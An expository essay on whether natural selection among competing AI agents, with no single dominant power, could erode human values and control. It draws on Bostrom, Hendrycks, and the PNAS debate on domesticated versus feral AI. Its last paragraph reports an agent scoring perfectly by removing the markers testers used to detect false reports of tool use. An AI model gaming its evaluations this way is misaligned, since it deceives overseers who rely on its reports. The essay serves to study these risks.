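# Natural selection among competing AI agents in a future with no single dominant power

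## Multipolar futures and natural selection

Natural selection among AI agents is a hypothesis about the long-run future. An AI agent here is a software system that pursues goals over many steps with little supervision. Suppose that many such agents, or the states and companies that run them, compete for computers, energy and money, with no authority above them all. Some kinds will gather resources and multiply faster than others. If that difference lasts long enough, the faster kinds will end up controlling most of the world's resources, whether or not any human or AI wanted that.

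In his 1863 essay "Darwin among the Machines", Samuel Butler supposed that machines would treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them. In 1991 Farmer and Belin argued that self-reproducing artificial life could evolve out of human control. Lo and Zhao (2026) discuss both essays in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* and use a mathematical model to ask when machines' dependence on people would be enough to ensure kind treatment.

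The argument needs a political premise (nobody can overrule everybody else) and a biological one (populations of competing variants change in a predictable direction).

### One power or several

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. This power can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and has effective control over the main features of its territory, including taxation. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that no rival could threaten would each be a singleton. Bostrom also counts a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another, provided it is binding enough to coordinate behaviour across the world. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

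A multipolar future is one in which several independent powers persist and none can overrule the rest. For example, three states might each have their own data centres, weapons and millions of AI agents. They might trade and sign treaties, but none could make the other two stop building agents. A singleton, a world with one dominant power, may also contain a great many agents with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does. Unlike a singleton, a multipolar world has nobody who can change the terms of the competition for everyone, for instance by taxing the fastest growers or capping the number of copies.

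It is an open question whether the future will be multipolar or a singleton will form. In 2005, Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would form eventually. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the question in a draft on what they call the polarity problem. In the simplest version, there are two power-seeking AI systems, and the second is some way behind the first. The first wins outright if it can prepare an attack in less time than the second's lag plus the time the second needs to prepare a defence. Otherwise both survive. This version leaves out bargaining and third parties, so it is more useful for identifying what the outcome depends on than for predicting it.

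Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the multipolar outcome. They reason that if each new system had a one-in-ten chance of sharing human values, a single winner would have only that chance of sharing them, whereas about a tenth of a large population would. But a tenth is only the initial share, and natural selection could change it.

### How software agents differ from organisms

A human couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, points out that an AI or an upload (a human mind running on a computer after a detailed scan of the brain) can copy itself almost at once and the copy needs no childhood, so a population of such minds might double in days or less. The copies can also be exact, because a few automatic comparisons with the original before the copy runs make an undetected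 error very unlikely.

A copied AI agent adds a worker, however, only if it has a computer to run on and electricity to power it. Lo and Zhao therefore measure an AI population in units of computing power, each enough to run one copy of a reference model, rather than by counting programs. The scale is already large. They cite OpenAI's report of roughly 10,000 agents working at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Once copying is nearly free, the growth of such a population is limited by how fast it, or its owners, can acquire hardware. The relevant growth rates may therefore be closer to those of an economy than to those of bacteria.

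Software agents also pass on deliberate changes. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) imagines AIs altering their own code as easily as a programmer edits any other program, with several generations passing within minutes. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system, is a small working example in which agents rewrite their own code, test the results and keep the versions that do better.

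The companion paper *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares how quickly a population adapts to a change in its environment in three cases. In the Darwinian case, each individual keeps the behaviour it inherited, and the population adapts only because better-suited individuals multiply. In the Lamarckian case, named after the naturalist who believed that organisms pass on what they acquire in life, individuals learn and their descendants inherit what they learned. In the agent-directed case, an agent also produces several variants of itself, tests them, keeps the best, and decides how long to keep searching. Darwinian adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best-suited type starts out rare. Inherited learning removes that obstacle, and self-directed search is faster still, so long as the learning is effective enough.

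### Lewontin's three conditions

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals in a population differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. A population evolves as long as all three hold.

The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, finds the last clause, which requires fitness to be heritable, too strong. If tall individuals have more offspring and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height brings no advantage from then on. It is therefore enough for the trait to be heritable. Lewontin's later wording, which requires variation, heredity and differential reproduction, avoids this problem. *Adaptation by Cumulative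 Selection* (2026) describes the recipe as a generally accepted summary, with most of the remaining dispute about the role of random drift.

A population of AI agents varies if its members differ in goals, skills or ways of working. Hendrycks expects them to differ because armies, companies and private users want different things from their agents. Bostrom notes that even if agents can be copied exactly, learning, new capacities and new combinations of mental modules would keep producing kinds that nobody planned. Some variants come from deliberate editing rather than chance. Godfrey-Smith allows that selection can still act on them, though he adds that it may then explain less of the result.

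Natural selection requires heredity, which means that new agents must resemble the agents they came from more than they resemble the population at large. A copy of a model's weights (the numbers it acquires in training, which determine most of its behaviour) meets this condition perfectly. Heredity also occurs, more loosely, when a developer adapts last year's model or one agent imitates another. Hendrycks argues that even a model trained from scratch inherits something when its developers reuse an old architecture and old data. Lo and Zhao observe that how faithful the inheritance is depends on design, not biology. A developer could in principle make it poor.

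**Differential reproduction.** Some kinds of agent must multiply faster than others because of their traits. Customers may order more copies of a useful agent, or an agent may earn money and rent computers to run copies of itself. A difference in speed is enough. Godfrey-Smith describes two types of cell that both reproduce by splitting in two, one daily and the other every second day. If they start in equal numbers, after ten days the fast type has 1,024 descendants for each original cell and the slow type has 32, so the fast type makes up 97 per cent of the population.

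Selection can occur in that story even though no one lacks resources. Lewontin stated explicitly that selection does not require scarcity, and gave the example of two strains of bacteria dividing at different speeds in more broth than they can use.

The recipe also applies whether human buyers or an impersonal environment does the selecting, and Godfrey-Smith considers the distinction between natural and artificial selection theoretically unimportant for biology. The distinction may matter a good deal for the future of AI, however, because buyers can change their minds about what they want. Whether real populations of AI agents would meet the recipe's three conditions is a separate, empirical question.

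### What the selected units may be

Lewontin's broader aim was to show that natural selection can act on anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits, from molecules to whole populations. In AI, it could act on several things. A prompt, the written instructions that steer a model, spreads when people paste it into their own systems. A model spreads when companies run more copies of it or build on its weights. Firms spread when they grow or others imitate them, and Bostrom explicitly counts the spread of organisational forms as reproductive success. A lineage, meaning an agent together with its copies and modified descendants, spreads by gaining resources to run more of them. A value, such as a preference for expansion, could spread through many models and firms at once if the agents that hold it do better than the rest.

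The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* distinguishes replicators, which make copies of themselves, from interactors, which interact as a whole with their environment. A firm is an interactor when it wins or loses a contract. The replicators may be the prompts and weights inside it, which can outlast the firm if a competitor takes them over.

Selection at one level can work against selection at another, so a claim that selection favours a trait is incomplete unless it specifies the unit being selected. Lewontin's example is a mould, *Aspergillus*, with a mutant particle in the fluid of its cells. Inside a cell, the mutant multiplies by suppressing the normal particle, but a mould left with only the mutant dies, so both particles persist. Similarly, an AI agent that is good at getting its colleagues to rely on it could spread through a company while making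 the company worse, until competition between companies counteracted its spread.

### The replicator equation

The standard mathematical description is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978 and which the mathematicians Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, survey. For lineages competing over resources it reads:

`dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f_mean)`

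Here x_i is the share of all resources that lineage i holds, and f_i is its growth rate, also called its fitness, which implies no moral merit here. The term f_mean is the average growth rate of all the lineages, weighted by their shares. A lineage's share grows in proportion to its present size and to the difference between the lineage's growth rate and the average. This follows because a share is the lineage's resources divided by the total. The lineage's resources grow at the rate f_i and the total grows at the rate f_mean, so the share grows at the rate f_i − f_mean.

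With only two growth rates, the equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_1 − f_2). The odds, x/(1 − x), then multiply by a constant factor every year. A lineage that starts with 1 per cent of all resources has odds of 1 to 99. If it grows one percentage point a year faster than everybody else, it reaches even odds after ln 99 divided by 0.01, or about 460 years. The table assumes continuous growth of 3 per cent a year for the fast lineage and 2 per cent for the others.

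| Year | Share of the faster lineage | Resources of the slower lineages (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 100 | 2.7% | 7.4 |
| 200 | 6.9% | 55 |
| 300 | 17% | 400 |
| 400 | 36% | 3,000 |
| 460 | 50% | 9,900 |
| 920 | 99% | 98 million |

An observer might hardly notice the change for two centuries. The timing depends on the gap in growth rates. A gap of ten percentage points would bring the crossing forward to year 46, while a tenth of a point would delay it for about 4,600 years. The slower side still gets overtaken in Lo and Zhao's model, where shocks strike at random, but there the same formula gives a lower limit on the expected time. In their simulations, the population typically needed between 600 and 2,200 AI generations, depending on the case, to settle near the mix that selection favoured. Each generation lasted months.

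The example makes the strong assumption that the gap stays constant for centuries. In Hofbauer and Sigmund's treatment, growth rates depend on which other types are present, so competition between two types has three possible outcomes. One type may displace the other, as in the table. The two may coexist stably, if each does better when it is rare. Or whichever type starts with a large enough share may win. New kinds of agent have to come from outside the equation, because a lineage with a share of zero stays at zero.

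A lineage's share of total resources can shrink while its holdings grow. In year 460, the slower lineages have just lost their majority, but they are nearly ten thousand times richer than when they began. Their holdings would shrink if total resources stopped growing, because one lineage could then gain only by taking from another. Bostrom distinguishes two ways of being outcompeted: running out of resources and dying out, or surviving with a dwindling share. He would regard even the second as a disaster, because of what the winners might do with the rest of the resources. The equation alone, with its constant gap, predicts only the dwindling share.

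## Bostrom's argument that unsteered evolution could remove what we value

A lineage can outgrow its rivals without being better in any other respect. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom uses this point against what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution will keep producing good outcomes because it has already produced minds and culture from simple replicators. He thinks the record so far is weak evidence for that belief. If life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, everyone able to look back on evolution would still live on a planet where it had gone well. Even if the rise of intelligent life was nearly inevitable, evolution could later eliminate what people care about. Bostrom presents this as a possibility that nobody has ruled out, not as a forecast.

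### The premises

The agents at risk are eudaemonic agents, Bostrom's term for those that keep consciousness and activities worth having for their own sake. The argument that they would lose out rests on five premises, though the essay does not number them:

1. There are many independent agents, and no authority can overrule them all.
2. Some of them will give up everything else for the sake of growth.
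3. Agents pass this willingness, like their other traits, to their copies and descendants.
4. The traits we value cost fitness, so an agent that keeps them grows more slowly than one that drops them.
5. The competition lasts long enough for the difference in growth to add up.

Together these give a heritable difference in growth rates that nobody corrects, and the replicator equation implies that eudaemonic agents will hold an ever smaller share of the world's resources. This can happen even if the valued traits slow growth only slightly. Suppose growth is proportional to the share of income an agent reinvests. Eudaemonic agents spend a tenth of their income on music and conversation and reinvest the rest, while a few rivals reinvest everything. If the rivals grow by 3 per cent a year, the eudaemonic agents grow by 2.7 per cent. Rivals who start with 1 per cent of all resources will then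 own half of them after about 1,500 years.

The conclusion does not follow if any premise is false. For example, a singleton (a single dominant power) could tax the agents that put growth first. The premise that some agents would put growth first is harder to deny. Bostrom thinks some people alive today would copy themselves many times and give up leisure if that helped them multiply. He argues that a society might have to ban experimentation and self-improvement altogether to keep new agents of this kind from appearing.

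Bostrom worries that the descendants of eudaemonic agents might turn to growth, but heredity could also fail in the other direction, with some descendants of growers turning to eudaemonic pursuits such as music. If growers' resources grow one percentage point a year faster, and a thousandth of those resources passes each year to heirs who become eudaemonic, the eudaemonic share of total resources stops falling at about a tenth.

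The process might also end early if a singleton forms or the gap in growth rates closes. But its effects could arrive well before differences in growth rates alone would produce them. Bostrom points out that a power expecting to be overtaken may cut back on art and leisure in advance.

### The mindless outsourcers

Bostrom's first scenario begins with people who upload their minds and make many copies of themselves. Neuroscience and AI advance until engineers can isolate a single ability, or module, from one uploaded mind and connect it to modules from others. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so standards spread, and some modules specialise in translating between different standards.

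An upload now has little reason to keep its own ability to do arithmetic when it can buy time on a better module. Next it hires a professional language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module to scan its goals and manage its affairs. Some uploads prefer to do these things themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans. They are less efficient than the uploads that outsource, which outcompete them over time.

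The result could be a rich and complex economy in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom objects to this outcome because nobody would be left to benefit from the wealth. He compares the individual modules to computer code, which people delete without guilt, and the large networks of modules to corporations and states, which people value only for what they do for human beings. He does not object to machines as such, and thinks a conscious mind on silicon matters as much as one made of neurons.

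The scenario assumes that minds can be split into separate modules efficiently. But a mathematics module might work well only with a language module shaped to fit it, and both might need a matching executive module. The most productive unit could then be about as complex as a human mind. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no reason to be confident in it. Human brains cannot copy skills into one another or exchange signals at high speed, and the best design under those limits may not be the best without them. Economists ask a similar question about why firms do some work themselves and buy the rest from others.

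### All work and no fun

In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers stay conscious but lose nearly everything that people enjoy for its own sake, such as humour, love, games, art, friendship, parenting and scientific discovery. People enjoy these things because enjoying them helped their ancestors. In a future economy, the fittest agents might instead do nonstop repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

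Present-day human life is a poor guide to whether evolution could remove what we value, because human generations are too long for selection to have adapted our tastes to modern conditions. Bostrom notes that a man who wanted as many children as possible would donate as much sperm as he could to sperm banks, but hardly any men do. He expects unrestricted copying of uploads to push their incomes down towards subsistence, which would leave them little to spend on anything but work.

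In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks how such work would feel. The website Qualia Computing reposted the passage as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017). In Bostrom's scenario, investors own the uploaded workers and can adjust their moods with the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery. The owners would choose whichever mood earned them the most, so long hours would reveal little about whether the workers were unhappy.

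Nobody knows which mood would make uploads most productive. People today rate their happiness at 3.1 on average on a scale from 1 to 4, which suggests that moderate happiness was useful to human ancestors. But Bostrom suggests that cheerfulness may have been useful mainly as a signal of good health and good standing, and uploads may not need to send that signal. If an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes gets the most work done, the workers could be miserable all their lives, and the future could be worse than an empty one. He imagines someone running on a steep treadmill with no break until death, 49 years away. If joyful eagerness works best, the same economy could be close to paradise.

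According to *Superintelligence 18*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, owners might also copy a worker for a single job and then switch the copy off, or select workers for liking a condition close to slavery. In the discussion below the summary, one reader pointed out that even very poor uploads could live without pain or hunger in luxurious-looking surroundings. Another replied that uploads who cared about the view would lose to uploads who ignored it and concentrated on their jobs. That is true only if the view distracts them, because selection would not remove a pleasure that has no effect on their work.

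### Whether valued traits cost fitness

An experiment with viral RNA illustrates selection removing what copying does not require. As Sotala recounts in *Technology will destroy human nature*, the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of the RNA in a dish with the materials it needed to replicate, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and kept repeating this. After 74 generations, the strand had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220. It had lost the instructions for making a protein coat, among other things, because it no longer needed one in the dish.

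AI agents in an economy would have to earn their computing power as well as copy themselves, and selection would preserve whatever traits helped them earn it. The experiment is good evidence that selection discards useless traits, but it doesn't show whether affection or curiosity would be useless to such agents.

The AI researcher Beren (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, argues that unsteered evolution would not remove what we value. Humans evolved under harsh competition for scarce resources yet have values, so a theory in which such competition destroys all values must be wrong somewhere. In this account, affection sustains mutual help, while play and curiosity make animals explore and learn. Anger leads them to punish cheats, and envy keeps any one of them from becoming too powerful. Ideals such as honour and justice spread because they help whole societies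 cooperate.

In an earlier paper, *Existential Risks*, Bostrom explains play in much the same way, saying that it presumably evolved in primates because it was adaptive. He worries that different activities may be adaptive in the future. So the dispute is mostly about whether the conditions that made human values adaptive will last.

Beren lists several of these conditions. The agents need roughly equal power, gains from trade, and repeated dealings in which they remember who cheated. They also need limited computing power, because a rule such as "never steal" saves an agent from working out each time whether stealing would benefit it. An AI with enough computing power could do that calculation in every case, and might cooperate for centuries without valuing honesty. AIs that could read one another's minds would have little use for the feelings that deter cheating, and AIs that could merge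 might stop trading as separate agents.

Cooperation could flourish in all of these cases, perhaps more than it does among humans, while friendship and honesty as people know them disappeared. The premise that valued traits reduce fitness therefore has to be judged one trait at a time. Curiosity seems relatively safe, since any agent that meets new problems has to explore. Dancing seems much less safe, unless it has some other use.

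### Play and art as costly signals

One possible use of play and art is to impress others. People danced and told jokes long before modern abundance, and Bostrom considers the theory that such displays are hard-to-fake signals of qualities that others cannot see directly. Only a healthy peacock can grow and carry an extravagant tail, so peahens have evolved to prefer males that have one. A poem or a lavish party might likewise be evidence of intelligence or wealth. If future agents also need to prove their quality, play and art might survive even though they produce nothing.

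Bostrom replies that many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and minds that reproduce by copying need no mates. This weakens the hope that such displays would survive but does not remove it, because these minds would still have to attract allies, customers and employers.

Bostrom also expects agents to have ways of proving their quality that use fewer resources. Banks already decide on loans by checking statements and ownership certificates rather than looking at whether the applicant wears an expensive watch. A future auditor might inspect a mind directly and certify what it found. The certificate would be hard to fake, but an honest agent would need very few resources to get one.

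Readers of *Superintelligence 17*, an earlier post from the same reading group, asked why men do not already court women by showing them audited accounts. One answer was that the first man to try it would look odd, which is a bad signal. Others were that people like to signal the same quality in several ways, and that a tasteful display is evidence of culture and social skill as well as money. Only the point about culture gives much hope that such displays will survive in the long run. A convention that survives because nobody wants to go first is unlikely to last for centuries among agents that gain by dropping it. Agents might still need to show social skill, but an auditor who could inspect minds might be able to certify that too.

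Finally, a costly signal need not be valuable in itself. Rival chiefs among the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest publicly destroyed great quantities of wealth at potlatch ceremonies, and young men in gangs prove their courage through violence. Even if future agents still used such signals, Bostrom sees no guarantee that they would be more like music than like these wasteful displays.

### Whether consciousness and pleasure would survive

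The outsourcing scenario requires that unconscious systems can do any job as efficiently as conscious ones. In *Can Goodness Compete?*, a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that this may be false. He imagines a world in which selection always favours agents that value power and growth for their own sake. Those agents would still have to build spaceships, solve new problems and outwit one another, so they would have to be highly intelligent. Any intelligent agent that models itself and the world, and can examine its own thinking, may be conscious to some degree. If so, competition could not remove consciousness without also removing abilities that competitors need.

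Carlsmith is more doubtful that other things we value would survive. He finds it harder to believe that pleasure simply comes with getting what one wants. He points to missiles, which are not especially beautiful, in reply to people who hope that whatever works well will be beautiful. Love might survive as a form of cooperation, but cooperation gives the strong little reason to be kind to the weak. He stresses that nobody knows the answers.

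Bostrom's suggestion about consciousness applies most easily to whole agents. His outsourcers have split themselves into modules, and an arithmetic module needs no model of itself. A large network of modules might need one to plan and to coordinate its parts. It would then matter whether the network as a whole could be conscious. People generally assume that corporations and states are not conscious.

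Pleasure and pain could also vanish while consciousness remained. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that an explicit description of its goals might motivate an artificial agent better than feelings of reward would.

*On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness* (2025) disagrees with Carlsmith's suggestion and argues that engineers could build machines of any level of intelligence with no awareness of their experience, even if artificial consciousness is possible. But a competitive economy would not necessarily produce such machines. Selection would tend to remove awareness if it used computing power and contributed nothing, but would favour it if it were the most efficient way to achieve some useful ability, even though other designs were possible.

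*Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) reports that researchers often, though not universally, regard consciousness in animals as an adaptation that improves decisions, perception and memory. Even if consciousness takes few resources in a brain made of neurons, it may take many in a computer.

It is also uncertain whether a digital system can be conscious at all. In the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), most participants thought that computer systems with subjective experience were possible in principle. One consideration in favour was that evolutionary pressures shaped human and animal minds, so similar pressures on artificial systems might produce digital minds. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classifies the reasons for doubt. Some are objections to the idea that computational organisation determines consciousness, while others rule out consciousness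 on digital hardware in particular. If one of the latter is correct, uploading would end a person's consciousness before any outsourcing began, and no one in an economy of uploads would ever have been conscious as an upload.

### Dying out or holding a shrinking share

The five premises imply only that eudaemonic agents' share of total wealth will shrink, which can happen even as their own wealth grows. Eudaemonic agents would die out only if the growers also took the wealth those agents already have.

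Bostrom thinks this could well happen, through open robbery or laws that favour the growers. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but he expects most of the wealth to flow to the more productive side. In *Existential Risks*, he adds that nearly perfect enforcement of property rights seems hard to achieve over cosmic distances.

Eudaemonic agents might survive for several reasons. A war over resources would probably not simply pit growth-loving agents against everyone else, and Bostrom notes that rival coalitions might bargain for the support of eudaemonic agents. If advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, those on the winning side would be permanently safe. Defence might also be easier than attack. One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance of this in space at perhaps 80 per cent, and guessed that unrestrained competition with growth-loving agents would therefore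 lose about 20 per cent of the future's value. But strong defences protect only territory that someone has already claimed, and growth-loving agents may reach unclaimed territory first.

Bostrom calls it a disaster even if the eudaemonic agents' share only shrinks, because the growers would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. In *Existential Risks*, he says more cautiously that this may or may not be a disaster, depending on how much potential is lost.

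That depends partly on whether the growers enlarge the total. Bostrom allows that they could be a net benefit if they did, as unconscious robots might by owning property and creating new wealth. In a finite universe, however, fast growers may only make resources run out sooner. In the earlier table, the slower lineages grow by 2 per cent a year and hold 1 per cent of all resources in year 920. If the supply runs out in that year, the slower lineages would have owned all of it about 230 years later without the fast lineage. The fast lineage therefore takes 99 per cent of the supply while adding almost nothing to the total in the long run.

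How bad this is depends on how value increases with resources. If twice the resources can support twice as much good life, the slower lineages have lost 99 per cent of what they could have achieved. But if each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of value, the slower lineages, having grown 98 million times richer, get about 80 per cent of the gain they would have had from owning everything. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 17* similarly remarked that someone who had been given the Earth would not much mind missing out on the Moon. Bostrom's verdict is much easier to accept if value rises in proportion to resources.

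The verdict also assumes that the growers' lives have little or no value. *Superintelligence 18* quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who compares people who reject their likely descendants to parents who disown a child. He advises them to first study those descendants' lives in detail, including what they enjoy and take pride in, though he accepts that some people may still reject them. If the growers do enjoy their lives, much less would be lost than Bostrom supposes, but they can feel enjoyment or pride only if they are conscious.

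## Whether populations of AI agents would undergo natural selection

Bostrom's scenarios assume that future agents would differ, multiply at different rates and pass on their traits. Hendrycks argues that AI development already works this way, because companies and armies compete to use the best AI and copy whatever succeeds. If he is right, selection can begin before agents can reproduce without human help.

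### Competition among companies and armies

Hendrycks expects many AI agents rather than a single dominant one. One AI could outpace all others only if it became powerful almost overnight, and he thinks AIs are more likely to spread gradually, improving at one task after another. Users also have reasons to keep a variety of agents. Specialists often outperform generalists, and a group of different models tends to make fewer errors than any one of them. A mixed population is also less likely to fail all at once, as a field planted with several strains of a crop is less likely to die of a single disease.

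To meet the heredity condition in the Price equation, a general formula for how the average value of a trait changes between generations, later individuals need only resemble earlier ones to some degree. AI systems that improve rapidly still meet this condition as long as each version has something in common with the one just before it.

Web browsers show how human choices can satisfy all three of Lewontin's conditions, even though browsers don't copy themselves. Internet Explorer once dominated the market, but it became slow and insecure, and users moved to rivals such as Chrome. Microsoft issued the last version of Internet Explorer in 2022 and now promotes a browser built on the same technology as Chrome, so Chrome's design has spread even to a competitor.

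Hendrycks expects competition to narrow people's choices about AI agents. A company might begin by checking all of an agent's work. After months without a mistake, it drops the checks to save money, and later it gives the agent vaguer instructions, access to a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Competitors that keep checking are slower and lose business. Governments face similar pressure from rival governments. He therefore sees little point in distinguishing artificial from natural selection here. If a firm has to choose whichever agent keeps it competitive, competition largely determines the choice, even though the firm formally makes it.

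He accepts that worldwide coordination could prevent this. Without it, he thinks anyone who considers selection negligible has to argue that AIs will adapt slowly, that there will be few kinds of them, and that competition will be mild.

This is a good argument that some selection is happening, but a weaker one that the results will be bad, since competition between browsers gave users a better browser.

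### Darwinian spaces

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but object that these are a bare minimum, and that a process can meet them without producing the ruthless competitors people associate with natural selection. They compare AI development with clearer cases using the idea of a Darwinian space, from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. Each dimension measures how closely a population resembles a typical evolving species in one respect. Slime moulds, empires and computer viruses are all atypical in some way.

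Whether a population undergoes natural selection depends partly on how faithfully its members are copied. Offspring must resemble their parents closely enough for improvements to last, but new variants must also arise. Most computer viruses copy themselves without changing, so selection soon has no variation left to act on. An AI model's weights are also copied exactly, but developers keep supplying new versions.

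Populations also differ in how smooth their fitness landscape is. A fitness landscape is an imaginary map on which neighbouring points are similar designs and height represents fitness. A population can climb a smooth landscape gradually, because small changes in design make small differences to fitness. On a rugged landscape, most small changes severely reduce fitness. Neural networks have a fairly smooth landscape, since training consists of many small adjustments to the weights. Ordinary program code has a more rugged one, because one wrong character can stop a program from running.

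In most animals, only eggs and sperm leave descendants, while muscle and skin cells work and die. Today's AI models have a similar division. Thousands of running copies serve customers, but the next version descends from weights stored at the company. The division becomes less clear when a running agent edits its own instructions or memory and passes them to other agents.

Natural selection also depends on how much an individual's own traits affect its success. Internet Explorer kept many users because some websites required it and Microsoft made it hard to remove. An AI model may likewise spread because its owner already sells widely used office software. The more such advantages matter, the less selection will shape the model itself.

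In typical cases of natural selection, individuals inherit their traits only from their parents, so lineages branch like a tree. AI companies borrow freely from one another, and anyone can build on a model whose weights are public. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens when lineages mix this much. Copying does weaken selection between lineages. If a lineage finds a technique that adds one percentage point to its yearly growth, and its rivals copy the technique two years later, the lineage's odds (its resources divided by everybody else's) will have risen by only 2 per cent when the gap closes. But the technique will have spread to the whole population, much faster than it could have by inheritance alone.

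The remaining differences arise because AI systems are designed. Evolution in nature mostly proceeds by small changes that arise regardless of their effects, while engineers can replace a whole system at once and partly predict how the new one will behave. Engineers also choose which versions to keep, which Boudry and Friederich consider the most important difference. Even if every new variant arose at random, engineers could still use foresight to decide which traits spread.

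### AI as a domesticated species

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most of them choose their own mates. An animal that escapes human control and breeds freely has gone feral.

Boudry and Friederich regard present-day AI as domesticated, because people decide which systems to build, release and discard. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, because dogs differ in temperament, puppies inherit it, and owners kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding. Yet many breeds have become meek and obedient. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks uses the minimal definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, but his prediction that AIs will become selfish relies on a narrower definition, in which nobody guides the selection.

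They do not claim that domesticated AI is safe. Its traits depend on what the breeders want. People have bred fighting dogs as well as spaniels, and an army that selected its AI systems for lethality would also be domesticating them.

The disagreement then becomes one about how much freedom breeders have under competition. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying and nuclear power both became safer while companies and states competed. Airlines advertise their safety, and a lapse can ruin them. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988, for example, contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Competition improved safety because passengers cared about it, regulators enforced standards and courts made companies pay for failures.

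They also acknowledge that, unlike these industries, AI has so many uses that regulators cannot easily list the ways it might fail, and that even its designers do not fully understand how it works. A multipolar future adds another difference, because a state can stop an unsafe foreign airline from landing at its airports but has much less power to stop a rival army from using agents that the state considers unsafe. The safety record of aviation is therefore better evidence about AI products that people buy than about AI that states use against one another.

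### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, AI systems evolve, but people set the selection criteria and control copying. In an ecosystem scenario, AI systems copy themselves in an open environment, and no one sets the criteria.

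Boudry replied in July with a letter, "Domesticated, not feral". *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of the letter, treats the breeder scenario as domestication and the ecosystem scenario as going feral. Both sides accept that the two scenarios are very different even though both meet Lewontin's conditions. They also agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous and that the debate about AI risk focuses too much on when AI will match human intelligence. Even simple replicators can cause trouble. In Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs compete for memory and processing time, parasites evolved, followed by other parasites that preyed on the first ones.

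The dispute is about how near the ecosystem scenario is and how well breeders can control what they breed. In passages that Boudry quotes, the PNAS paper argues that farm animals are a misleading comparison. Farmers select for milk or coat colour, which doesn't affect whether they can control the animal, whereas developers select AI for intelligence and so reduce the advantage that lets people stay in charge. Boudry answers that chess computers have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. But a chess program has no information about its operators and can only choose moves, so it is poor evidence about AIs that understand their own situation. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich themselves expect companies to build such AIs because they will be more powerful.

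The PNAS paper also objects that nobody controls the breeding as a whole. Anyone can copy and modify a model with public weights, and different users select for different things. Boudry replies that this has been normal throughout the history of domestication. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced medieval crops and today's dog breeds without a central programme. He adds that breeders with different tastes should produce many kinds of AI instead of one selfish kind. This is a good reply where tastes differ, but it is less convincing for traits that all buyers want, such as low cost and success at the task, because selection for those traits would push every breed in the same direction.

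Some selectors may also have harmful aims. Even if a company trains its model to be docile, a social media platform may then favour versions that hold people's attention, and criminals may favour versions that evade filters. Boudry accepts that this could do harm, but compares it to tobacco companies making cigarettes more addictive, and argues that people seeking profit would be responsible rather than blind evolution. This distinction is useful to regulators, who can fine a company but not an evolutionary process, though it does not make the resulting systems any less dangerous.

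### Whether breeders can see what they breed

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because developers will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour. Tests of behaviour can easily miss rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic once in a million uses, ten thousand tests would have about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, but a billion uses would produce about a thousand catastrophes.

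Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that this is a risk but notes that breeders have always worked this way. For thousands of years they selected dogs by looks and temperament without knowing any genetics. But in *The Selfish Machine?*, he and Friederich mention that breeders have sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by reactivating a dormant gene. A faulty AI model could also do more harm than an unexpectedly vicious dog, which can hurt only a few people, because a company may run a million identical copies of the model.

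An agent could also pass its breeders' tests while defeating the tests' purpose. Lo and Zhao describe an experiment in which an agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that testers used to detect false reports of tool use.

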